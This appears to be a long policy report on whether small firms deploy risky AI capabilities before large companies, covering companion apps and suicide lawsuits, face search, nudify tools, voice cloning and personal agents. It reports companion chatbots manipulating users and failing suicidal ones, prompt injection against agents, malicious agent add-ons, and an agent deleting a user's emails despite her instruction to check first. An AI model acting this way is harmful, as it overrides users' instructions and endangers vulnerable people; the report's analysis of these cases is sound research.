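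These prices are about three years old and don't show how large the market is today, but they do show that customers paid extra for a model that didn't refuse requests. WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, a free model from 2021 that was much weaker than ChatGPT, yet its buyers paid several times the normal price. A seller starting a similar service now could build it on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro and offer hacking skills that only a few dozen vetted organisations had in April 2026.

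## Companion apps

Companion apps are chatbots designed for an ongoing personal relationship with the user. Small companies were already selling them while Google was still keeping its best chatbot from the public. By contrast, the large laboratories had powerful hacking models before anyone else.

### Who sold companions first

Replika, one of the oldest companion apps still in use, launched in 2017. Each user creates a single companion, an animated figure that lives in a room and keeps a diary. April 2020, early in the pandemic, was Replika's best month until then, with half a million new downloads, according to Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) in *Playing Games with My Heart*. They cite counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025.

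In January 2020, Google described Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. Google did not release a demonstration, citing concerns about safety and bias. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of the engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for public access and that executives had refused, at least once because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, where users invent characters and publish them for others to talk to. It opened to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three months later, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023.

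This case fits the ordering claim much better than the spread of hacking skill did. Google, the incumbent, held back a capability it had, and people with less to lose deployed it. Google's caution also fits the reputation term in the decision rule, since an offensive chatbot could have damaged a search business worth far more than any companion app.

But the order depends on how we define the capability. If any chatbot offered as a friend counts, an incumbent came first by three years, because Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a chatbot designed as an emotional companion, in China in 2014. If only a chatbot that can improvise on any subject counts, Character.AI preceded ChatGPT by a few weeks, which is too short a lead to mean much. The claim that small companies come first is strongest for consumer companion products outside China. Small companies there faced little competition from larger ones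 for years, and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, added companion characters only in 2025.

Character.AI was never a tiny firm, either. Its founders knew how to train a large model from scratch, and investors put in $150 million and valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the company and hired the founders back, so the incumbent paid for what the newcomer had built, as in speech recognition.

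Companion apps took in $150 million from mobile users between January and March 2026, over 12 times their total for the same months of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). TechCrunch reported in 2025 that the top tenth of the apps, about 34 of 337, took 89 percent of the revenue. The most famous apps do not dominate the market. Character.AI never earned more than $5.3 million in a month, and three months at that level would be only about a tenth of the $150 million. Chai, a rival with more than 10 million users, reached about $40 million a year, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. Testing only two or three well-known products therefore leaves out most of the market by revenue.

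### The lawsuits and the bankruptcy

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Other families brought similar cases. Huang and Martineau report in *Before Google’s $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup* that some of Character.AI's employees had worried about its effects on children before the Google deal.

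In 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots and called the change more conservative than its peers' policies (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The Garcia case ended in a settlement in October 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the death.

On 12 October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed high legal costs, difficulty making a profit and potential investors' fear of litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). Adams told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

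Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the financial figures that 404 Media found in Adams's declaration. The table shows the 2026 totals as monthly averages.

| | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Revenue in the company's best month | 5.3 |

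Computing alone cost more than the company ever earned in a month. Even if revenue had matched its peak in every month of 2026 and the company had paid no lawyers, it would have lost about $4.2 million a month. It lost $8 million to $9 million in August. Legal bills and all other expenses therefore account for at most about half of that loss, and probably less, since revenue must have been below its peak in most months. Koebler reports that the company called its business unsustainable even without the legal problems.

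The Character.AI case is evidence that liability can hurt a start-up before any court orders it to pay. The company needed new investors to cover its losses, and potential investors were afraid of the lawsuits. Adams had an obvious motive to blame litigation rather than the business, but it is plausible that investors would avoid a company with 46 governments investigating it. In the decision rule, a start-up's R should therefore include its next round of funding, which can be nearly everything it has. Character.AI is a poor example of a firm that took risks because it was judgment-proof. In 2023, it had raised enough money to pay for many settlements, so it had reason to fear a lawsuit.

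Liability may do less to deter the next owner. On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for its app. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bidder was formed the day before and that Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with $24.7 million in cash, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) identifies the backer as an investment fund, Octave Fund I. Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The sales still needed the court's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

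If Smirks and Pangs owns little besides the app, it will be close to judgment-proof. American bankruptcy law also often lets a buyer take over a business without the seller's debts. Past victims would then have to claim against what remains of Character.AI, and future victims against a company with few assets. Shavell's remedy of making a wealthier party liable is somewhat relevant, because Garcia also sued Google.

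The conversations are among the assets for sale. Jones recounts that during tests by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the original terms, which put no limits on how the buyer could use or resell the chats. The company then announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it would not transfer under-18 accounts or their data. Jones points out that deleting a child's chats does not necessarily remove what a model has learned from them.

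### The same user for every chatbot

Lawsuits cannot show whether companion apps are more dangerous than other chatbots, because the people who seek out a companion may be lonelier to begin with. A simulation avoids this problem by giving every product the same user. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, MIRROR-Eval. Most of the researchers work for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean regulator.

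The study used six personas: a girl aged 13, a boy aged 17, men aged 19 and 42, a woman aged 26 and a widow aged 68. Each persona had two versions, one with thoughts of suicide but no plan and one with a plan. One of Google's open models played the personas in 20-turn conversations with eight publicly available chatbots. Four were companions: Replika and three Character.AI characters (a friend, a therapist and a bully). The other four were general assistants. Each version of each persona had ten conversations with each chatbot, for a total of 960.

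OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including agreeing with the user's hopeless beliefs, playing down the danger, and taking the place of professional care or human company. It could flag several kinds in the same reply.

| Chatbot | Average flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, bully | 17.4 | 86.7% |
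| Character.AI, friend | 15.9 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, therapist | 15.1 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10.0% |

The companions averaged 15.1 flags per conversation and the general chatbots 5.0. Grok accounted for about 60 percent of the general chatbots' flags, and without it their average falls to about 2.7. Grok, a large company's general assistant, did as badly as Replika, and a regulator who inspected only products sold as companions would have missed it. GPT-5.5 and Claude were much safer, but nearly half of their conversations still contained at least one flag.

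The gap was especially wide in how often the chatbots pointed people towards help. When the persona had no plan, the companions offered crisis resources or a referral in 5.4 percent of conversations, compared with 82.9 percent for the general chatbots. In one conversation, the widow said she was about to act on her plan, and Replika told her to rest when she was ready. Grok recognised the risk in 85 percent of its conversations, but it still collected five or more flags in about the same share.

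The companions also did worse when the persona had a suicide plan. Their average rose from 10.9 flags without a plan to 19.2 with one, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Liao and colleagues warn that the AI judge may flag more when talk of suicide is explicit, but that should have raised GPT-5.5's count too. The companions averaged the most flags, 29.2 per conversation, with the widow who had a plan, and many of MorningCall's customers would resemble her.

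On one measure, displacing human connection, most of the general chatbots did worse than the companions when the persona had no plan. GPT-5.5 received 2.5 flags per conversation, Gemini about 2.7 and Grok 4.0, while the four companions ranged from 1.3 to 2.4 and Claude received about 0.6. Grok, for example, told the widow that she could come back and talk to it at three in the morning. When the persona had a plan, GPT-5.5 and Gemini fell to about one flag per conversation, fewer than any of the companions, while Grok rose to 5.0.

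### How far the results go

Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but they did not check the labels that GPT-5.4 assigned. GPT-5.4 might favour GPT-5.5 because OpenAI made both, although it flagged Claude less often than it flagged GPT-5.5, and deciding whether a reply mentions a crisis line takes little judgment. The personas used Singaporean English and other local languages, which some of the chatbots may handle badly. Because the users were simulated, the test measures dangerous replies rather than injuries.

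The results for Character.AI are for PipSqueak 2, the default model when the researchers ran the test in mid-2026. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes how the app replaced models that users liked with this one, while adding adverts, content filters and age checks. The company had also begun adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own, to save money. PipSqueak 2's scores may therefore be a poor guide to the product that Setzer used. A 13-year-old who gave her real age could no longer have had these conversations.

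Ryan Brewster and colleagues, a separate team, reached a similar conclusion with more products in JAMA Network Open in October 2025. They tested how 25 popular chatbots responded to simulated adolescents who described suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault or a drug problem. General assistants responded appropriately much more often than companions did. Together with MIRROR-Eval, this is fairly good evidence that well-known companion apps handle a crisis worse than most general chatbots do.

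The harm-rate claim also requires knowing how often real users are in crisis. KQED reports that Character.AI has roughly 12 million monthly users, who spend about two hours a day there. That gives them more chances to receive a bad reply than someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe, so harm per user is probably higher on Character.AI, although harm per hour may differ by less.

ChatGPT could still do more total harm than Character.AI because its audience is much larger. Rauh and colleagues put that audience at over 800 million people a week, about 67 times Character.AI's monthly audience. In MIRROR-Eval, Character.AI's conversations were about five times as likely as GPT-5.5's to contain five or more flags. If users of both products talked about suicide equally often, ChatGPT would have about 13 times as many such conversations. Companion users probably talk about suicide more often, but they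 would have to do so about 13 times as often for the totals to be equal.

MIRROR-Eval covers only two companion companies, both well known, and three of the four companion products came from Character.AI. It is not direct evidence about tiny apps such as MorningCall. A tiny app built on GPT-5.5 or Claude might keep much of the model's caution, or the founders' instructions to be warm and agreeable might weaken it. Liao and colleagues could not tell whether the companions' failures came from the models, the instructions or other parts of the product.

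Some of the problem is already present in the models that small firms build on. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen et al., 2025) tested five general models, outside any companion product, on 100 prompts, 90 of them about emotional relationships and boundaries. A psychotherapist on the research team found between 10 and 16 percent of the replies concerning, for example because the model encouraged dependence. When a second model reviewed each exchange and stepped in where necessary, the average share of concerning replies fell from 12.9 to 5.2 percent. An existing safety filter, Llama Guard 4, caught none of them. These rates are rough because the prompts were single messages and only one person rated the replies. Even a two-person firm could afford to add a second model as a safeguard.

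### Attachment as a product

Rauh and colleagues examined the apps' design rather than their replies in an emergency. From more than 130 companion apps, they considered those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise their characters, and chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher set up each app on a freshly reset phone, followed a script, bought a subscription, tried to cancel it, and came back after 4 and 25 hours to see how the app had tried to regain the user's attention. Two people then independently annotated most of the recordings.

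The audit found a substantial number of "dark patterns", meaning designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, in all five apps. These included 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information. Linky has slot-machine games and sends messages that appear to come from other people. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advert whenever the user opens a chat. The audit explains how a companion app might cause dependence, but it does not show that niche products cause more dependence than general chatbots, because it did not measure harm to users or include general chatbots.

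How an app responds when a user tries to leave is a good test of such a design. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied how six companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these replies kept people talking longer, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps, a wellness product called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so companion apps evidently don't need them.

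Companion apps also help people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching videos did. The benefit recurred over a week of daily use. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3 percent credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts.

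A week is too short to show whether someone comes to depend on an app, and the students' survey had no comparison group. Even so, 30 people believe an app kept them alive, which is a reason not to treat every conversation with a companion as harmful. Nothing in these studies suggests that lonely people benefit from the apps' worst features, such as slot-machine-style rewards, guilt-tripping messages, or the failure to mention a crisis line.

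### Which harms reached general chatbots

Several harms became public in companion apps before they did in general chatbots.

| Harm | Companion app | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Replika users' posts, 2017 to 2021 | Concerning replies in tests of five models, 2025 |
| Encouraging a deluded person before violence | Replika, December 2021 | ChatGPT, reported in 2025 |
| Alleged role in a suicide | Chai, reported in 2023; Character.AI, lawsuit in October 2024 | ChatGPT, lawsuit in August 2025; Gemini, lawsuit reported in March 2026 |

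Laestadius and colleagues found evidence of dependence in 582 posts that Replika users had written about their mental health. Some users felt that the chatbot had needs and that they had to look after it. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill the Queen. He had told a Replika companion that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. Rauh and colleagues cite reports from 2025 that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions that ended in suicide and murder.

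These dates support the early-warning claim. The suicide lawsuit against Character.AI came ten months before the one against OpenAI, and the lead was several years for the other two harms. But part of the lead exists because ChatGPT was not released until November 2022, so no general chatbot of its kind could have caused these harms when Replika first did. Publicity may also have affected the order, because a family who had read about Setzer would have been more likely to look through a dead child's ChatGPT history. An earlier death connected with a general chatbot could have gone unnoticed.

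Not every disturbing behaviour took years to reach a mainstream product. In February 2023, within days of its launch, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The table also includes only harms that spread, so it cannot show how many others stayed in companion apps or how many false alarms a regulator would have raised.

Still, the warning about suicide was specific enough to act on. Garcia's lawsuit described a teenager who grew attached to a chatbot over months of conversation. Ten months later, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his death, and the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. People normally have long conversations with companion apps, so anyone who took the Garcia case as a warning about chatbots in general would have had ten months to test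 ChatGPT for that weakness.

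## Four capabilities that large companies withheld

Companion apps are one case in which newcomers sold what a large company had held back. Four other capabilities have a similar reputation: identifying strangers by their faces, making sexual images of real people, cloning voices, and acting as a personal agent with broad access to someone's accounts. In most of these cases, who deployed first depends on whether a restricted version counts as deployment.

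### Identifying strangers

In May 2011, Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a conference that Google had built face recognition and then "withheld it", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* He said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and decided to stop. Computerworld's *Google won't dabble in facial recognition search system* quotes him predicting at another event that "some company, by the way, is going to cross that line".

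Google's system was weak by later standards. According to the Star Tribune, Schmidt said it had a 50 percent chance of identifying someone photographed from the front if at least 13 pictures of them were online. Facebook later built a similar system. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book about face recognition, describes a video of it in Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*. An engineer wore a smartphone on the brim of a baseball cap, and it called out the name of whoever he looked at. Facebook did not release its system either, although it had been suggesting the names of users' friends in photos they uploaded since December 2010.

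The first well-known tool for identifying strangers was FindFace, which the Russian start-up NTechLab launched in February 2016. It matched a photo against profiles on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. Within about two months, members of an online forum were using it to identify women who had appeared in pornography, and were harassing them and their families. NTechLab later closed the public app and focused on governments and businesses.

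Clearview AI and PimEyes both began in 2017. Clearview copied billions of photos from websites, including Facebook, and searched them with algorithms that were easier to build because researchers had shared their work openly. In The Markup's *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid In Public"* (2023), Hill calls Clearview's product an ethical breakthrough rather than a technological one, because the company did what others had been unwilling to do.

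An early version of Clearview kept anti-fascists out of a party for Donald Trump's inauguration. The company also gave the app to potential investors and business owners. One of them, the supermarket owner John Catsimatidis, used it to identify a man who was having dinner with his daughter. Police forces then became its main customers. Hill describes a case in which an officer from the Department of Homeland Security searched for the face of a man in an image of child abuse. The officer found him in the background of a photo from a bodybuilding convention, which led to his arrest.

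PimEyes remained open to anyone. Its owners moved its headquarters from Poland to the Seychelles, and a later owner registered the company in Dubai. The New York Times' *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* (2022) reports that PimEyes had tens of thousands of subscribers. Users had to tick a box saying that the face was their own, but nobody checked. In Allyn's *'Too dangerous'* (2023), the chief executive said that PimEyes had detected only a few hundred cases of misuse, such as stalking. The company had about 12 staff, and the figure excludes any misuse they didn't notice.

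Both tools have hurt people. Police in Georgia arrested Randall Reed for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, because a Clearview search matched him to a suspect. He spent a week in jail. Cher Scarlett, a computer engineer, found that PimEyes linked her face to explicit photos from an abusive audition when she was 19. She paid $299.99 for a plan that would hide them, and the company later refunded her. A month after PimEyes accepted her separate opt-out request, a search still found the photos.

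Facebook paid more than 12 times as much as Clearview to settle claims under the same Illinois law on biometric data, although its product was much milder. Shavell's theory of judgment-proof firms would predict this difference. Facebook paid $650 million over its friend-tagging feature. Clearview could not afford a comparable sum, and in 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave the claimants a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million. But Clearview also agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to private individuals and businesses, and in October 2026 it was still fighting a British fine and arguing that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

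Meta, Facebook's parent company, has come closest to following. It ended face recognition on its platforms in 2021, but Mehrotra and Cameron (2026), in *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, found an unreleased feature called NameTag in the app that accompanies the glasses. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) adds that the code had been in the app since January and that the app was on more than 50 million phones. The code included models to detect faces and convert them into biometric signatures, which NameTag would have compared with a database on the user's phone. Meta removed nearly all of the code the day after Mehrotra and Cameron's report and called the feature "purely exploratory".

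Even without NameTag, people had already used Meta's glasses to identify strangers. In 2024, two Harvard students connected the glasses' inconspicuous camera to a small company's face-search tool and identified people on the Boston subway, as the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) reminded Meta in a letter.

### Sexual images of real people

In June 2019, an anonymous programmer began selling DeepNude, a $50 program that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The programmer had adapted pix2pix, an image tool that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had published. The programmer withdrew DeepNude within about a day of the news site Motherboard reporting on it, but copies spread online.

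No large company is known to have built such a product and shelved it. Several could have built one but did not want the business. Their refusals became clear in 2022, when image generators improved. OpenAI removed explicit pictures from DALL·E 2's training data, and Google declined to release its own generator, Imagen. That August, the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, and people soon adapted it to make sexual images.

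By then, versions of DeepNude had been operating on the messaging service Telegram for years. The security firm Sensity reported in October 2020 that users of one network of Telegram bots had publicly shared fake nudes of about 105,000 women. Most of the targets were private individuals. In September 2023, 34 "nudify" websites drew 24 million visitors, according to the research firm Graphika. That month, families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had been sharing fake nudes of more than 20 local girls, some as young as 11.

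xAI, a large company, followed in December 2025, when its chatbot, Grok, gained a feature that let people edit images on the social network X. Users asked it to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the estimate comes from a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly in that time.

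The sample is large enough for the main figure, but the estimate for children rests on only about 100 images, so sampling error alone would allow a total from about 19,000 to 28,000. What the images showed is more uncertain. CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. CCDH also did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish whether the people had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Many of these images may therefore have been milder than DeepNude's, and some showed people who did not mind, such as Elon Musk, who controls xAI and reposted an image of himself in a bikini.

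Even if only one in 20 images showed a real person who had not consented, Grok would have posted 150,000 such images in 11 days. The Telegram users took about a year to expose 105,000 women. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Grok may have made many images of the same person, but most small tools could not have matched its pace. Grok also posted its images where the victims' friends and colleagues might see them.

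X limited the feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and added more restrictions several days later. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X on 15 January. The United States had already passed a law requiring platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a request, but platforms did not have to comply until May 2026.

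Delaying the technology by a few months would not have helped the victims much, because a teenager cannot use that time to protect her school photos from editing. The useful defences are limits on the tools and quick removal of the images, and xAI could have built both before it launched the feature.

### Cloning voices

Adobe demonstrated a program called VoCo in November 2016. With about 20 minutes of a person's recorded speech, it could make that person appear to say whatever the user typed. Adobe never sold it. Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, opened a test version of a similar tool in September 2017. It needed only about a minute of speech but asked users to record set sentences in their own voice.

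In 2018, Google researchers described a system that could imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio. They published the method but not the software. In June 2019, Corentin Jemine, a master's student in Belgium, posted his own version of the system, which anyone could download, though its results were crude.

Microsoft was more cautious. From February 2021, it sold custom voices to customers it had approved, who had to supply many recordings and proof that the speaker had agreed. In January 2023, its researchers announced VALL-E, a model that could copy a voice from only three seconds of speech, but Microsoft did not release it. Meta withheld its Voicebox model that June because of the risk of misuse. OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which needs 15 seconds of speech, in late 2022, but did not announce it until March 2024 and then offered it only to a small group of partners.

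The start-up ElevenLabs opened its voice tool to the public in January 2023. Within days, people on the forum 4chan were using it to imitate celebrities reading hateful texts. ElevenLabs then restricted cloning to paying customers, which gave it a way to trace them. A year later, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The magician who made the recording for a political consultant said it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Investigators traced the audio to ElevenLabs, which suspended the account. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million.

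In March 2025, Consumer Reports tested whether it could clone a voice without the speaker's permission using six companies' products.

| Company | Check on the speaker's consent |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | The user ticks a box |
| Descript | The speaker must read out a statement of consent |
| Resemble AI | The first clone requires a live recording |

The testers got past Resemble AI's check by playing a recording from a computer, though the resulting clone was less convincing. At the four companies that relied on a checkbox, nothing stopped the testers from using someone else's voice. The founders of MorningCall could have set up their service to call a customer in his daughter's voice without asking her.

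The test did not cover any of the largest companies, so it does not show whether their products are safer. But it weakens the idea that small firms skip safeguards because they have little to lose. ElevenLabs, which investors had valued at more than $3 billion that January, relied on the tick box for its quick clones, while Descript, a much smaller company, required a spoken statement.

Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, published the weights of a voice model called CosyVoice in July 2024. It could copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, and Alibaba could not check whose voice its users copied.

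### Agents with access to everything

An AI agent is more useful if it can read its owner's email, open files and use accounts. Such access also makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them. In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 customers a version of Claude that could act in their web browsers, and kept the trial small while it worked on preventing these attacks. In its own tests, the attacks had succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them.

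OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent a month earlier. It could connect to a user's email, but it worked on a virtual computer that OpenAI controlled and asked for confirmation before important steps such as purchases. The large companies were therefore selling agents, but with restrictions.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published a less restricted agent in November 2025 and renamed it OpenClaw in January 2026, as it was becoming very popular. It is free software that runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and can keep working while the user is away. It uses an existing model such as Claude or GPT, so Steinberger did not need to train one. Users decide how much it can access, and many gave it access to nearly everything.

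Problems appeared within weeks. The security firm Koi examined 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public library and found that 341 of them, about 12 percent, were malicious. In February, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described how OpenClaw had started deleting her emails although she had told it to check with her first. She had to run to her computer to stop it. The agent had lost her instruction when it condensed its record of a long session.

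Steinberger joined OpenAI the same month to work on personal agents, and OpenClaw passed to a foundation. In March, Anthropic began letting Claude operate a customer's own Mac and accept tasks from their phone. Claude requested permission before using each app.

### How long large companies took to follow

The table compares the first well-known niche product that was open to almost anyone with the closest equivalents from large companies. "Comparable" is a judgment, especially for agents, since Anthropic's version has more safeguards than OpenClaw.

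| Capability | Restricted version from a large company | Open niche version | Comparable version from a large company | Niche to large company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying strangers | Facebook, friends only, December 2010 | FindFace, February 2016 | Meta, built but not launched by June 2026 | More than 10 years |
| Sexual images of real people | None known | DeepNude, June 2019 | Grok, December 2025 | 6 years 6 months |
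| Voice cloning | Microsoft, approved customers, February 2021 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | Alibaba, July 2024 | 1 year 6 months |
| Personal agents | OpenAI, July 2025 | OpenClaw, November 2025 | Anthropic, March 2026 | 4 months |

Other reasonable choices would change the intervals. The voice interval is about five years if it starts from Jemine's software instead of ElevenLabs. If Lyrebird is counted, a small company was ahead of Microsoft's restricted service too. For faces, the Russian search company Yandex may be an exception, because by 2019 investigators were using its ordinary image search to find other photos of the same person.

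The table supports the claim that niches are first to deploy capabilities without safeguards. In all four cases, a small company or a lone programmer was the first to offer an open version. The table gives much less support to the claim that niches are first to have the capabilities. Facebook was recognising friends' faces five years before FindFace, and OpenAI was selling an agent before OpenClaw existed. Often the newcomers mainly removed a restriction, which takes far fewer resources than inventing the technology.

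The intervals get shorter down the table. Large companies may now follow faster, but the order of the cases would produce some of this pattern anyway. OpenClaw was only 13 months old in December 2026, so if a large company had followed it by then, the interval could be at most 13 months. The table also can't include a recent capability that a large company won't copy until 2032.

Sexual images best support the early-warning claim. DeepNude, the Telegram bots and the nudify sites showed that people would use such a tool on women they knew and on children. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that users on X were asking Grok to remove women's clothes in public replies, and that it often responded with pictures of them in underwear or bikinis. xAI therefore had more than six years of evidence from niche products and seven months from its own product.

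A warning can also go unused because its recipients do not recognise it. About six months before Hill exposed Clearview in January 2020, the company demonstrated its app to Democratic state attorneys general in a private box at a Rolling Stones concert. Hill told The Markup that some found it creepy, but none opened an investigation. Monitoring would have helped here only if it had also given someone a duty to act.

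No scandal as large as the New Hampshire call has involved Microsoft's or OpenAI's voice-cloning tools, but it is difficult to tell whether the danger was overestimated or the companies' caution prevented harm. When OpenAI limited Voice Engine two months after that call, it specifically mentioned the risks of imitated voices in an election year. That decision may have prevented harmful uses of its product, which a regulator might overlook when concluding that the harms stayed in the niche.

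Agents fit the early-warning claim less well. Three months before Steinberger published OpenClaw, Anthropic had measured how often hidden instructions could hijack its own agent. OpenClaw revealed how much access ordinary people would give an agent and how quickly criminals would write add-ons for it, but Anthropic's published tests had already shown the basic weakness.

### The problem of selected cases

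These four capabilities are famous because someone released them after large companies had hesitated. Suppose large companies withheld 20 capabilities and small firms were the first to release five of them. A researcher looking for examples of small firms going first might find four of those five and conclude that small firms always release what large companies withhold, when the true rate is one in four. The actual number of withheld capabilities is unknown, because companies seldom announce what they have decided not to build or sell.

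Advanced hacking skill is a clear counterexample. Only other large laboratories caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, because no small firm could afford to train such a model. The four capabilities in the table cost far less to reproduce. DeepNude and Jemine's voice software were each built by one person using published research, and Steinberger could rent the model he needed.

Small firms also withhold capabilities. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to search for new medicines. For a conference on weapons risks, its researchers reversed the part of their software that steers away from toxic molecules. In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers described the experiment in 2022 but did not release the molecules. The decision rule explains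 this choice, since the list had no lawful market and the possible harm was enormous. The case also suggests that a company's size matters less to the decision to withhold when a capability has almost no legitimate customers.

Clearview is also an awkward example of a niche deployer because, although its first users were wealthy acquaintances of the company, thousands of police departments have used it since. An inspector who watched only informal consumer apps might have found the harassment through FindFace and the photos PimEyes exposed, but would have missed the arrest of Randall Reed.

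Some niche products may never have a mainstream successor. Allyn reported in 2023 that technology analysts expected large companies to release advanced face search eventually to stay competitive. Three years later, Meta had written the code but not switched it on, and senators were pressing the company even about the glasses it was already selling. In a letter to Meta published by Senator Markey's office (2026), three senators asked how the company would obtain consent from every passer-by whose face the glasses scanned. Nobody has a practical answer, and that may keep the feature off the market for longer than any of the intervals in the table.

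## Small firms and unapproved use at work

Famous cases, such as the products that large companies withheld, can mislead. Millions of ordinary businesses also decide whether to use AI. If small ones generally adopted it sooner than large ones, that would support the ordering claim with much broader evidence than a few notorious apps.

### AI use by size of firm

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the results of the six surveys up to 4 October 2026.

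| Employees | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

These businesses were answering a question about AI "in any of its business functions". Until mid-November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12 percent of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. By February 2026, about 30 percent said yes to the broader question. Most of that jump probably comes from the new wording, but the rise since then, from 30 to 40.7 percent, does not. On 19 October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, so later results may not be fully comparable.

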